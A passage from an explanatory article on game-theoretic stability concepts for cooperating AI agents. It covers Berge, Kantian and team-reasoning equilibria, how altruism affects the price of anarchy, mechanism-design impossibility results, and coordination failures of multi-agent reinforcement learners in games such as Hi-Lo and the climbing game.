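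Haller objects that this doesn't give selfish players a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Each still gains by defecting, whatever the other does or believes, so neither has a reason to trust an announcement that the other will follow the Berge rule. According to Haller, the 2015 version of the paper answers that each player should believe the other is a conditional cooperator, who cooperates if and only if the first player does. But when the players move simultaneously, neither can see the choice it is supposed to match. The belief would make sense if each player thought it was moving first and being watched, but Haller points out that someone would still have to explain how both came to think so. Both would also be wrong, as Whiff was in reasoning that Poof would match whatever Whiff did.

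The objection is weaker for AI agents whose developer builds the rule into them, because those agents don't need a selfish reason to follow it. But a developer with that much control could build welfare-maximising agents instead. The situational rule gives the couple in the concert game 4 each, a total of 8, when 10 is possible. Haller adds that the rule doesn't help in games where the players have to take different roles.

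### How concern for others can keep a bad outcome stable

Welfare-maximising agents have their own problem, which computer scientists have studied most closely in congestion games. In these games, each player chooses one or more resources, such as roads or servers, that slow down with use. The *price of anarchy* is the total delay at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. A value of 1 means every equilibrium is optimal. The price of anarchy for a class of games is the value for the worst game in the class.

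Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that concern for others can make this worst case worse. Their result covers games in which each resource's delay is a linear function of the number of players using it. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, state the bound in a convenient form. If every player minimises its own cost plus λ times everyone else's, with λ between 0 and 1, the price of anarchy is

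(5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ).

This bound is 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for welfare-maximising ones. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) also reports the bound for players who care more about others than about themselves. On the same scale it is 2 + λ, so it grows without limit as players approach pure altruism. This is because a pure altruist whose job is stuck in a slow queue will leave it there even when a fast server is idle, since moving it would help nobody else.

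Chen and colleagues attribute the higher bound for welfare-maximising players to how one player's move affects everyone else. A player who cares about those effects has more reasons not to move, so more outcomes are stable.

*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) gives an example of how this can happen. Ada's and Ben's agents can each run a job on one large server or split it across any two of three small servers, A, B and C. With t users, the delay is t + 9 on the large server, t + 2.5 on A, and 2t + 1 on B and on C. A job's total delay is the sum of the delays on the servers it uses.

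| Ada's agent uses | Ben's agent uses | Ada's cost | Ben's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large server | B and C | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A and B | B and C | 8.5 | 8 | 16.5 |
| A and B | A and C | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Suppose the agents start in the first row. If Ada's agent is selfish, it moves to A and B, which lowers Ada's cost by 1.5 and raises Ben's by 2. Ben's agent then does better by moving from B to A, and the total cost falls to 15, the lowest possible. A welfare-maximising agent would not make the first move, because that move alone raises the total from 16 to 16.5, so the agents would stay in the first row even though the two moves together would lower the total. Milchtaich shows that the first row is stable only if λ is at least 0.75. Below that, the only stable outcomes are optimal ones.

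The problem can be much worse when agents share a bill. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents split the cost of a database that charges $100 a night, and an equally good one charges $10. A selfish agent would switch, since its user would pay $10 instead of $50. The other agent would follow, and each user would then pay $5. A welfare-maximising agent would not switch alone, because that would raise the users' combined bill from $100 to $110. Chen and colleagues prove that in cost-sharing games of this kind with n players, the price of anarchy is n/(1 − λ), which grows without bound as λ approaches 1.

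In both examples the agents are trapped, as in Hi-Lo. Unlike in Hi-Lo, selfish agents would escape, because they gain individually from a step along the way that is bad for the group.

The bounds describe the worst equilibrium in the worst game, so they don't predict what will happen to any particular group. Milchtaich points out that the worst game may differ from one value of λ to another. The best equilibrium tends to improve as concern rises. Chen and colleagues prove that in linear congestion games its total cost is at most 2/(1 + λ) times the optimum, so for welfare-maximisers (λ = 1) it equals the optimum.

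In some classes of game, even the worst case improves. If every player chooses one server from the same list and delays are linear, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 for welfare-maximising ones. It rises again once players care more about others than about themselves, and returns to 4/3 at λ = 7/3. Equal concern also works better than excessive concern in the concert game.

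If everyone cares about the others' benefit, the worst case also improves in road traffic and other systems with so many users that each has a negligible effect. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies traffic in which some drivers minimise total congestion and the rest are selfish. In the worst case, this mixture produces more congestion than if everyone were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when the two groups are equal in size, and it vanishes as either group approaches the whole population.

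### Designing rules for agents that protect one another

So far the agents have played whatever game they were in. An operator might hope to improve the outcome by choosing the game, for example by writing the procedure agents use to decide which tool their users will share. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) prove in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* that Berge play makes it harder to improve the outcome this way.

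In their model, the agents know everyone's preferences and the designer doesn't. The designer starts with a goal, which lists the acceptable outcomes for every possible combination of preferences. The designer then chooses a *mechanism*, which consists of the messages each agent may send and a rule that turns those messages into an outcome. The mechanism *fully implements* the goal if, whatever the preferences are, every acceptable outcome arises in some equilibrium and no equilibrium produces any other outcome.

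Suppose Ada, Ben and Cara need to share one of three tools, x, y and z. They rank them as follows, with the best first:

- Ada: x, z, y
- Ben: x, y, z
- Cara: y, z, x

The designer wants to implement the "king-maker" rule, which accepts Ben's favourite and Cara's favourite, here x and y. The economist Eric Maskin showed that this is possible with three or more selfish agents. One agent names another as king, and the king chooses.

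No mechanism can do this in Berge equilibrium. If one could, it would have an equilibrium that produces x and another that produces y. Suppose Ada's agent sends its message from the y equilibrium and Cara's agent sends its message from the x equilibrium. In the y equilibrium, the other agents do the best they can for Ada given her agent's message, so no combination of their messages can give her anything she prefers to y. Since y is her last choice, the outcome has to be y. By the same reasoning, the outcome can't be anything Cara prefers to x, which is her last choice, so it also has to be x, which is impossible because x and y are different outcomes.

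By protecting each user in this way, a Berge equilibrium limits what the other agents can achieve for that user whenever the user's own agent sends the same message. The limit holds even if the other agents send messages from a different equilibrium. The mechanism has to satisfy all these limits at once. Nash equilibrium doesn't create them, because it only limits what an agent can do for its own user.

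Savva and colleagues' main theorem covers the case where users may rank the outcomes in any order without ties. In that case, if a goal never accepts an outcome when there is another that everyone prefers, and a mechanism fully implements the goal in Berge equilibrium, then the goal is dictatorial. This means it always selects the same user's favourite outcome, whatever the others want.

The proof assumes that there is no dictator. Then for each user there is some case in which the goal accepts an outcome other than that user's favourite, which we can call the user's target. If each agent sends its message from its own user's case, the mechanism produces some outcome w, and no user likes w better than their target. We can then give the users new preferences, in which each ranks everything they preferred to their target first, then w, then the rest. The mixed messages are a Berge equilibrium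 under these preferences, so the goal must accept w. If there were an outcome that every user had preferred to their own target, everyone would now prefer it to w, and the goal would be inefficient. So there can be no such outcome. But Savva and colleagues can arrange the users' preferences in a cycle, as in a voting paradox, so that whichever outcome the goal accepts, the targets can be chosen so that every user prefers the same outcome to their own target. This is a contradiction, so there must be a dictator.

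Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler had proved the same result for selfish agents in 1978, but only for groups of two. Efficient goals without a dictator are possible with three or more selfish agents, but they remain impossible under Berge play for groups of any size.

Savva and colleagues also prove that a designer who can implement a goal in Berge equilibrium can implement it in Nash equilibrium. The reverse is true for two agents but not for more. With selfish agents, a designer can ask everyone to report the preferences and an acceptable outcome. If all but one report the same thing, the designer knows who deviated and can ignore that agent. In Berge equilibrium, the designer has to guard against a deviation by everyone except one agent. If two agents report x and the third reports y, the two may have changed their reports to help the third agent's user, or one of them may have changed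 its report together with the third agent. The designer can't tell which happened, so it doesn't know whom to ignore.

These results are less damaging for an operator of AI agents than they sound, because full implementation requires every equilibrium to be good. An operator may be satisfied with one good equilibrium that the agents reliably play. Savva and colleagues note that research with this weaker aim has mostly found that concern for others helps, for example by bringing the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level.

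The dictatorship theorem also depends on allowing every possible strict ranking. When people are being matched in pairs and everyone prefers any partner to none, a designer can implement the stable matchings in Berge equilibrium. Being single then doesn't exceed anyone's ceiling. The comparison with Nash equilibrium doesn't require allowing every strict ranking, and the king-maker example needs only the three rankings above.

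The theorem also applies only to Berge equilibrium, not to every kind of helpful agent. In groups of three or more, altruistic or welfare-maximising agents may settle on outcomes that are not Berge equilibria. The designer in Savva and colleagues' work must also take the agents' behaviour as given, while a developer can change it.

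## What other stability concepts fit agents that support one another?

Berge's condition is so strict that groups of three or more agents often have no Berge equilibrium. Game theorists have weakened the condition, combined it with Nash's, and proposed tests that do not require altruism. These alternatives differ in which agents may change their actions and whose payoff counts when they do.

### One helper at a time

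Schouten, Borm and Hendrickx (2019), in *Unilateral support equilibria*, ask each agent to support the others individually instead of as part of a group. A joint choice s* is a *unilateral support equilibrium* if, for every agent i, every other agent j and every action tⱼ that j could take,

pᵢ(s*) ≥ pᵢ(tⱼ, s*₋ⱼ).

An outcome is stable if no agent could do more for any one of the other users by changing only its own action.

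With two agents, unilateral support equilibrium is the same as Berge equilibrium, because "all the others" are then a single agent. In larger groups, every Berge equilibrium is a unilateral support equilibrium, but not the other way round. Suppose each of three agents controls one spare machine, which it can lend to one of the other two users or leave idle. Each user has a job worth 1 that needs both of the other agents' machines. A Berge equilibrium would have to give every user two machines, or six in all, but there are only three, so no Berge equilibrium exists.

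The three agents are in a unilateral support equilibrium when they all leave their machines idle, since one machine alone can't run anybody's job. They are also in one when Ben's and Cara's agents lend their machines to Ada and Ada's agent leaves its machine idle. Ada's job then runs, and no single agent could get a second job running. The weaker condition therefore admits a useless outcome as well as a good one that Berge's condition excludes.

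If the agents share one payoff, unilateral support equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium, because a switch that raises one user's payoff raises every user's. It therefore allows some outcomes that Berge equilibrium rules out. In the earlier example, where a joint job is worth 9 if at least two of three agents choose the fast server, all three choosing the slow server is a unilateral support equilibrium.

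Some games have no unilateral support equilibrium either. In the software library game, a single agent, Cara's, would have to choose 1 to help Ada and 0 to help Ben, but it can't choose both. In the gift game from Pykacz and colleagues, an agent that gives its unit to one user could always have done more for the other by giving it to them instead.

*On the existence of unilateral support equilibrium* (Crettez and Nessah, 2020) establishes when these equilibria exist. It also covers a version for groups divided into coalitions, in which agents support only their own coalition and agents outside any coalition follow Nash's rule. This version could describe one company's agents sharing servers with agents from elsewhere.

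### Adding up the others' payoffs

The simplest way to guarantee an equilibrium is to make each agent altruistic, so that it maximises the sum of the other users' payoffs. In the software library game, Ada's agent then chooses 1 and the other two agents are indifferent between their options, so four outcomes are stable.

| s₁, s₂, s₃ | Ada, Ben, Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
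| 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |

Altruistic agents could stay at a total of 3, while welfare-maximising agents would go to 5. If the altruistic agents gave even a small weight to their own users, they would also go to 5, because Ben and Cara each gain 1 if their own agent chooses 1.

A finite game of this kind always has an equilibrium if the agents can randomise. When two actions are equally good for an agent, so is any random mixture of them, which means the agent's set of best responses has no gaps. Nash's theorem combines this with a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a joint choice in which every agent is responding as well as it can. The theorem still applies when each agent adds up the others' payoffs, because this changes the numbers in the table but each agent still chooses only its own action.

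This argument fails for Berge's condition because the support comes from several agents at once. In one of Haller's examples, Ada does best when Ben's and Cara's agents both choose 0 or both choose 1. If each agent tosses its own coin, their choices match only half the time, so they would have to share a coin to mix these two best ways of supporting her.

Summing payoffs treats one unit for Ada as worth the same as one unit for Ben, which an agent's designer may not want to assume. The *altruistic game* instead keeps the payoffs separate, so each agent's payoff is a vector listing what every other user gets. If an outcome is unstable whenever one agent could raise any number on its list by switching, the stable outcomes are the unilateral support equilibria. Under a looser rule, a switch counts as an improvement only if it raises at least one number and lowers none.

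In the software library game, neither Cara's agent nor Ben's can make a switch that helps somebody and hurts nobody, so the looser rule accepts either choice from each of them, and the stable outcomes are the four in the table. In the gift game every outcome is stable. A finite game with randomising always has an equilibrium under the looser rule, because a switch that helped somebody and hurt nobody would also raise the sum, as well as any weighted sum with positive weights. Cara's agent would choose 1 if it counted Ada double and 0 if it counted Ben double. The looser rule permits both choices, so it doesn't predict much.

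Gao and Larbani (2020, *Mutual Support Equilibrium*) introduce two further concepts, the altruistic equilibrium and the mutual support equilibrium, to represent behaviour people show in experiments. They give sufficient conditions for each to exist. Other researchers have used "altruistic equilibrium" for the looser rule above, so the term's meaning varies between papers.

### Support that also survives self-interest

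An operator may not know whether the agents on its servers are selfish or altruistic. A *Berge–Nash equilibrium* is stable in both cases, because it is both a Berge equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. No agent can do better for its own user by changing its action alone, and the other agents can't do better for that user by changing theirs, even jointly. In the Stag Hunt, the only such outcome is for both agents to contribute. In Hi-Lo, both choosing the fast server and both choosing the slow one qualify. The prisoner's dilemma and the concert game have none. Of Haller's twelve types of symmetric two-player game, eight have at least one in which neither agent randomises.

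Vaisman's stricter version of Berge equilibrium adds only the requirement that each agent get at least what it could guarantee itself. Colman and colleagues write that a selfish player could not gain by being the only one to deviate from such an outcome, but Ada and Ben's game is a counterexample. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 20, more than the 10 it can guarantee itself, so Vaisman's condition holds. A selfish agent would still get 25 by defecting while the other cooperates.

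*Strong Berge equilibrium* is not a stricter kind of Berge equilibrium, despite its name. One agent's action again stays fixed while the others may change theirs together, but what matters now is whether any of those others would gain:

pⱼ(s*) ≥ pⱼ(s*ᵢ, t₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every other agent j and every joint action t₋ᵢ.

With two agents, strong Berge equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium, because only one agent is free to move while the other's action is held fixed. It therefore selects mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. With three agents it is very demanding. In the earlier social dilemma, each agent earns 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, and everyone then loses 1 for each defector. If all defect, each gets 2. But if Ada's agent is held to defecting, the other two can raise Ben's payoff to 3 by having Cara's agent cooperate while Ben's defects, so universal defection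 is not a strong Berge equilibrium. Every strong Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, and universal defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so the game has no strong Berge equilibrium.

Deghdak and Florenzano (2011) describe strong Berge equilibrium as more stable than strong Nash equilibrium. This is true for groups that leave somebody out, because strong Berge equilibrium rules out joint moves that benefit even one of the movers, while strong Nash equilibrium rules out only those that benefit all of them. But strong Berge equilibrium does not cover moves by all agents together. For example, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a strong Berge equilibrium, although both agents would gain by switching together.

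De Marco and Morgan (2007), in *Slightly Altruistic Equilibria in Normal Form Games*, start from self-interest and use a little altruism to choose among Nash equilibria. Every finite game has a slightly altruistic equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma it is mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium.

### What if everyone changed as I do?

The economist John Roemer argues that cooperation doesn't require altruism. Agents in a *Kantian equilibrium* care only about their own payoffs, but when considering a change in action, each asks what would happen if everyone changed in the same way, rather than if it alone changed. The name comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow.

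In its simplest form, the test compares only outcomes in which everybody takes the same action. Ada's and Ben's agents would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because 20 is more than 10, and choose the fast server in Hi-Lo, because 9 is more than 7. In the concert game both people would go out, because 4 is more than 3, avoiding the altruists' mistake. If they can randomise, they do the same as a welfare-maximising couple who can't settle which of them should go.

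Istrate notes that a symmetric finite game always has a randomised Kantian equilibrium, because the agents choose the best of a continuous range of shared probabilities. Finding one is NP-hard even with two players. Ties can also prevent agents from coordinating. If two servers are equally fast and sixteen agents each pick one at random, the chance that all sixteen pick the same one is 1 in 32,768.

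When actions are amounts, Roemer's *multiplicative* version asks what would happen if everyone scaled their action by the same factor. A joint choice x is an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every factor a ≥ 0 that the game allows,

pᵢ(x) ≥ pᵢ(a·x).

In Apt and Schäfer's tragedy of the commons, an agent that takes a fraction s of the resource gets s(1 − t), where t is the total taken. If all the agents scale their takes by a factor a, this agent gets a·s(1 − a·t), which is highest when a·t = 1/2. Any division in which the total is 1/2, the team optimum, is therefore a Kantian equilibrium. No finite concern for total welfare could keep the total at 1/2.

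Both equal and unequal divisions can pass the multiplicative test. Two agents could take 0.25 each, or one could take 0.4 and the other 0.1. In the *additive* version, everyone changes their action by the same amount instead of the same proportion, and only the equal division passes.

#### When one agent does not ask the question

Kantian agents are easy to exploit. Suppose Ada's and Ben's agents each choose how many units of work to contribute to shared documentation. Each unit adds 1 to both users' payoffs, and contributing x units subtracts x²/2 from the payoff of the agent's own user. A selfish agent contributes 1 unit whatever the other does. With two selfish agents, each user gets 1.5. With two Kantian agents, which contribute 2 units each, each user gets 2. If a Kantian agent meets a selfish one, it contributes about 1.62 units, and its user gets about 1.31 while the selfish agent's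 user gets about 2.12.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, prove that the same ordering holds for a whole class of such games. They then measure contributions from the selfish level, which is 1 unit here, so that Kantian agents scale only the part of each contribution above it. A selfish agent has no excess to scale, so scaling changes only the Kantian agent's own contribution, and its best choice is to contribute 1 unit as well. Both users get 1.5, and the selfish agent gains nothing from meeting a Kantian.

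Two Kantian agents can still contribute 2 units each. But contributing 1 unit each also passes their test, because both excesses are then zero and scaling zero leaves it at zero. Sloev and Lianos assume that the agents choose the better of the two equilibria, the same assumption that is in doubt in Hi-Lo.

#### Kant and Berge compared

Ünveren, Donduran and Barokas (2023), in *On self- and other-regarding cooperation*, compare Kantian equilibrium with Berge equilibrium. They find that in symmetric games, apart from those with exceptional payoffs, any Pareto-efficient Berge equilibrium is also a Kantian equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, is both. So in symmetric games, agents that support each other and agents that ask "what if everyone did this?" can often settle on the same good outcome. The result doesn't cover the concert game, because the altruists'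 outcome there is inefficient. According to Haller, they also show that in the two-player games they study, symmetric or not, any efficient outcome that is both a Berge and a Nash equilibrium is also a Kantian equilibrium.

One technical choice weakens these results. For games with a finite list of actions, Ünveren and colleagues apply the multiplicative test to the probabilities of the actions. Probabilities must add up to 1, so one action has to take whatever probability is left after the scaling. Haller points out that an outcome in which everyone chooses this leftover action always passes, however bad that outcome is. In Ada and Ben's game, mutual cooperation passes whichever probability the test scales, but mutual defection passes only if the test scales the probability of cooperating.

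In asymmetric games, Kantian and Berge equilibria usually differ. Haller describes a model by Crettez and Musy in which countries choose their laws. Each country has its own ideal but also wants its laws to match the others'. In a smaller version, Ada's and Ben's agents write summaries in a shared log. Ada's ideal length is 1 page and Ben's is 4. Each user loses the squared gap between their own agent's length and their ideal, plus the squared gap between the two agents' lengths.

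| Rule | Ada's agent, Ben's agent (pages) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare-maximising | 2.2, 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Nash | 2, 3 | 4 |
| Berge, at best | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Additive Kantian | 1, 4 | 18 |

At a Berge equilibrium, the two summaries must be the same length, because Ben's agent does best for Ada by matching her agent's length, and vice versa. Any shared length is an equilibrium, but even the best one leaves the users worse off than selfish play would. The Kantian agents do much worse. If both lengthened their summaries by the same amount, the gap would stay the same, so each agent ignores the gap and writes to its own user's ideal length.

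A more basic objection is that the Kantian question rests on a false picture of cause and effect. Istrate cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who considers it a form of magical thinking because the agent acts as if it could influence choices outside its control. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, citing experiments in which they often judged an action by imagining everyone doing it. The experiments show that the concept describes some human reasoning, but not that the reasoning is sound. As with Harsanyi and Selten's axiom, a developer can avoid the problem by giving every agent the same rule.

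### What do we want?

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed theories of *team reasoning*. As Colman and colleagues describe it, an agent asks what "we" want and what it should do to help achieve it. It looks for the joint choice with the highest collective payoff, which they take to be the sum of the players' payoffs. If there is only one such choice, the agent does its part.

In Hi-Lo, the best joint choice is for both agents to choose the fast server, so each team reasoner chooses it. Neither first needs a reason to expect the other to do the same, so they avoid the regress that arises in individual reasoning. Team reasoners also contribute in the Stag Hunt and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff even though it isn't a Nash equilibrium of the material game.

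Team reasoning is different from a disposition to maximise welfare. Two welfare-maximising agents can get stuck on the slow server because each decides what to do based on what the other will probably do. Team reasoners may have the same payoffs, but they use them differently to choose their actions.

Team reasoners can take different roles, unlike agents that only compare identical actions. Suppose that in Regan's lawn example, Charlotte crossing alone were worth 12 and Emily crossing alone were worth 11. Two team reasoners would have Charlotte cross and Emily stay off, for a payoff of 12. If they could only consider taking the same action, without randomising, they would both stay off and get 10. But Regan's original example has two equally good plans, and team reasoning gives no way to choose between them.

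#### Knowing who is on the team

It makes sense for an agent to do its part only if the others are doing theirs. Haller reports Sugden's view that the players must have common knowledge that they are rational members of a team, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Sugden considers this no less plausible than game theory's usual assumption that rationality is common knowledge.

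Haller replies that standard theory can assume less. In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed that players in two-player games can arrive at a Nash equilibrium without any common knowledge. This is a fair point against Sugden's comparison, but it doesn't settle which equilibrium the agents will reach in Hi-Lo, where both choosing the slow server is also a Nash equilibrium.

In practice, an agent may not need to be certain that the other reasons as a team member. Suppose Ada's agent thinks that Ben's agent does so with probability q, and that Ben's agent will otherwise choose the slow server. The fast server is then the better choice if q is above 7/16. If an agent that isn't a team reasoner would choose at random, the fast server is better whatever q is. Agents from one developer could easily meet the 7/16 threshold, but an agent meeting a stranger might not.

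#### Evidence from people

Altruism, Kantian reasoning and team reasoning all recommend cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation there can't distinguish between them. Hi-Lo is more useful, because Kantian reasoning and team reasoning give agents a reason to prefer the fast server, while altruism doesn't.

Researchers can also separate the theories by telling people what the other player has done. Colman and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Batson and Ahmad, in which participants in a prisoner's dilemma knew before choosing that the other player had defected. Nobody in the control group cooperated, but 45% of the participants whom the researchers had led to feel empathy for the other player did. An altruist would cooperate whatever the other player had done, since cooperating always gives the other player more. The result suggests that people can be altruistic towards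 someone they feel for, but that ordinary cooperation depends on expecting the other person to cooperate too. That is consistent with team reasoning, but also with simple reciprocity.

Colman and colleagues cite more direct evidence from experimental games, published by Colman, Pulford and Rose in 2008, in which participants used team reasoning quite frequently. Istrate, however, cites a public goods experiment in which 30% to 40% of participants were purely self-regarding. Team reasoning is therefore a plausible account of how some people coordinate, but not of how everyone does.

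The table below compares the concepts for finite games. "Either" means that two outcomes are stable, one where both agents choose the fast server and one where both choose the slow one. The Kantian row uses the version in which everyone takes the same action.

| Concept | Who may change action | Whose payoff counts | Does one always exist? | Prisoner's dilemma | Hi-Lo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | One agent | Its own user's | Yes, with randomising | Defect | Either |
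| Berge | All agents but one | The user of the agent that stays put | With two agents and randomising; not always with three | Cooperate | Either |
| Unilateral support | One agent | Each other user's, separately | As for Berge | Cooperate | Either |
| Sum of others | One agent | The other users' total | Yes, with randomising | Cooperate | Either |
| Vector payoffs, looser rule | One agent | The other users', if none loses | Yes, with randomising | Cooperate | Either |
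| Berge–Nash | One agent, or all but one | Its own user's, or that of the agent that stays put | No, even with two agents | None | Either |
| Strong Berge | All agents but one | Any mover's user's | With two agents and randomising; not always with three | Defect | Either |
| Kantian | Everyone, in the same way | Each agent's own user's | In symmetric games, with randomising | Cooperate | Fast |
| Team reasoning | Everyone, in any way | The whole group's total | Yes, but there may be several | Cooperate | Fast |

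## Do learning agents find the good stable outcomes?

Kantian agents and team reasoners choose the fast server in Hi-Lo because their rule makes them compare joint choices. Many AI agents instead learn their behaviour through *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earned the most reward. The equilibrium these agents reach depends partly on what happened while they were still making mistakes.

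### Learning from one's own reward

In *independent learning*, each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. Ada's agent keeps an estimate, Q(a), of what each of its actions is worth, and repeats three steps:

1. It picks an action, usually the one with the highest estimate but sometimes another, in order to explore.
2. It receives a reward r. This is whatever its disposition counts, such as Ada's payoff or the two users' total.
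3. It moves its estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward: Q(a) becomes Q(a) + η(r − Q(a)), where η is between 0 and 1.

Meanwhile, Ben's agent does the same. This is a simple form of *Q-learning*. When an agent learns alone, its estimates converge to the true averages if it keeps trying every action and η shrinks at a suitable rate. With two agents, the average Ada's agent is estimating changes whenever Ben's agent changes how it acts.

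This doesn't always cause trouble. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) had independent learners play a game that pays both agents 10 if their actions match and nothing otherwise. The learners quickly coordinated, settling on each of the two equilibria in about half the trials.

*Policy gradient* methods adjust an agent's probabilities directly, in whichever direction would raise its expected reward if the others kept behaving as they do now. In Hi-Lo, let p and q be the probabilities that Ada's and Ben's agents choose the fast server. Raising p changes the expected payoff at a rate of 9q − 7(1 − q) = 16q − 7, so Ada's agent raises p if q is above 7/16 and lowers it if q is below 7/16. Ben's agent adjusts q in the same way, based on p. If both learn at the same speed in small steps, they end up on the fast server when p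 + q starts above 7/8 and on the slow one when it starts below. From random starting points, they end up on the slow server about 38% of the time.

In a *Markov game*, the agents' actions affect both their rewards and the next state. It is a Markov potential game if a single function, the same for all agents, changes by the same amount as an agent's total reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. This is always true when the agents share one payoff. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* that if each agent in such a game follows the gradient of its own reward, the group comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If the agents have to estimate their gradients from experience, the bound grows to 1/ε⁶, so ten times the accuracy could take a million times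 as many steps.

The proof works because each agent's gradient is also the gradient of the potential, so the agents' separate updates together perform gradient ascent on the potential. This process can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. In Ada and Ben's original game, selfish agents would end up at mutual defection, where the potential is highest.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) later reduced the number of steps to the order of 1/ε for a related method in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, assuming that agents can evaluate their policies exactly. But faster convergence doesn't lead to a better outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty in common-payoff games as getting separate agents to select the same optimum.

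### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier designed a game in which learners tend to miss the optimum. Both agents receive the number in the cell.

| | Ben's agent: X | Ben's agent: Y | Ben's agent: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent: X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Ada's agent: Y** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Ada's agent: Z** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The team does best when both agents choose X. Both choosing Y is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switched alone would get at most 6.

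Early in training, the agents explore a lot, so each has a partner that acts almost at random. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the average reward for each action with such a partner.

| Action | Average for Ada's agent | Average for Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|
| X | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| Y | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| Z | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Z looks best to both agents, so they both start by choosing it and get 5. This is not an equilibrium. As Ben's agent keeps exploring, it finds that Y earns 6 against a partner that chooses Z, and it switches. Ada's agent then finds that Y earns 7, and it switches too. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the agents followed this path and then stayed at 7.

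To go from 7 to 11, both agents would have to switch to X together. If Ben's agent chooses only between X and Y, X is the best action for Ada's agent only when Ben's agent chooses it more than about 77% of the time, which is far more often than occasional exploration would produce. Yet the optimum would be quite robust if the agents started there. If each normally chose X but picked at random among the three actions in a fraction of rounds, X would remain the best choice for both until that fraction passed 52%.

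This failure is called *relative overgeneralisation*. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it by its cause, which is that the actions of a worse equilibrium earn more on average against an arbitrary partner than those of a better one. The better equilibrium that the agents miss is called a *shadowed equilibrium*.

Giving the learners more information doesn't help much. Claus and Boutilier also tested *joint-action learners*, which see what their partner did and keep a separate estimate for every joint choice. Such an agent can learn that the payoff is 11 when both choose X. But when it picks an action, it weights each payoff by how often its partner has chosen the action that leads to it, which brings back the same averages. Some modern systems use a centralised critic, a component that evaluates all the agents' actions during training. According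 to *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this gives the same expected gradient as a separate critic for each agent.

Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learners will almost surely settle on some equilibrium if the learners keep trying every action but explore less and less. They add that this may take too long to be useful in complicated games, because an agent that has seen its partner do one thing hundreds of times needs a lot of contrary evidence before it expects something different.

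A large penalty for failing to coordinate can lead learning agents to a worse stable outcome. In the *penalty game*, two agents each get 10 if both choose X or both choose Z, 2 if both choose Y, a penalty k if one chooses X and the other Z, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses at random, X and Z each earn (10 + k)/3 on average and Y earns 2/3, so Y earns more once k is below −8. With a penalty of −100, the agents almost always ended up choosing Y and getting 2.

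### Discounting a partner's mistakes

If averaging over a partner's mistakes causes the problem, agents could average less. An optimistic learner values each action by its best possible result, assuming the partner cooperates. In the climbing game, Ada's agent would value X at 11, Y at 7 and Z at 6, and Ben's agent would also prefer X.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies this idea to policy gradients. In the climbing game, the ordinary method settled on a payoff of 7 after ten updates, while the optimistic one reached 11.

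Optimism can also mislead agents. In the penalty game, optimistic agents value X and Z equally and can't tell which one the partner will choose. Claus and Boutilier found that these agents did badly, but reached an optimum every time if they also considered how likely the partner was to make the matching choice. Optimistic agents also overvalue actions with random rewards. If an action gives a reward of 20 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an agent that remembers only its best result values the action at 20, although its average reward is 2. *Lenient* learners therefore ignore many low rewards early in training, when a partner's exploration probably caused them, and fewer later.

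Wang and Sandholm's *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* gave the first method certain to reach a team optimum in any Markov game where all agents have the same expected payoff. Their example has three agents, which we can imagine each choosing one of three servers. The payoff is 10 if all choose the same server, 5 if all choose different ones and −20 if exactly two match. There are three optimal equilibria and six inferior ones.

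Each agent builds a "virtual game" in which every optimal joint choice has a reward of 1 and any other has a reward of 0. The six inferior equilibria now have the same reward as a mismatch, so the agents no longer get stuck in them. To choose among the three optima, each agent looks at a random sample of recent rounds and responds to what the others did. Once the sample points to one optimum, the agent sticks with it.

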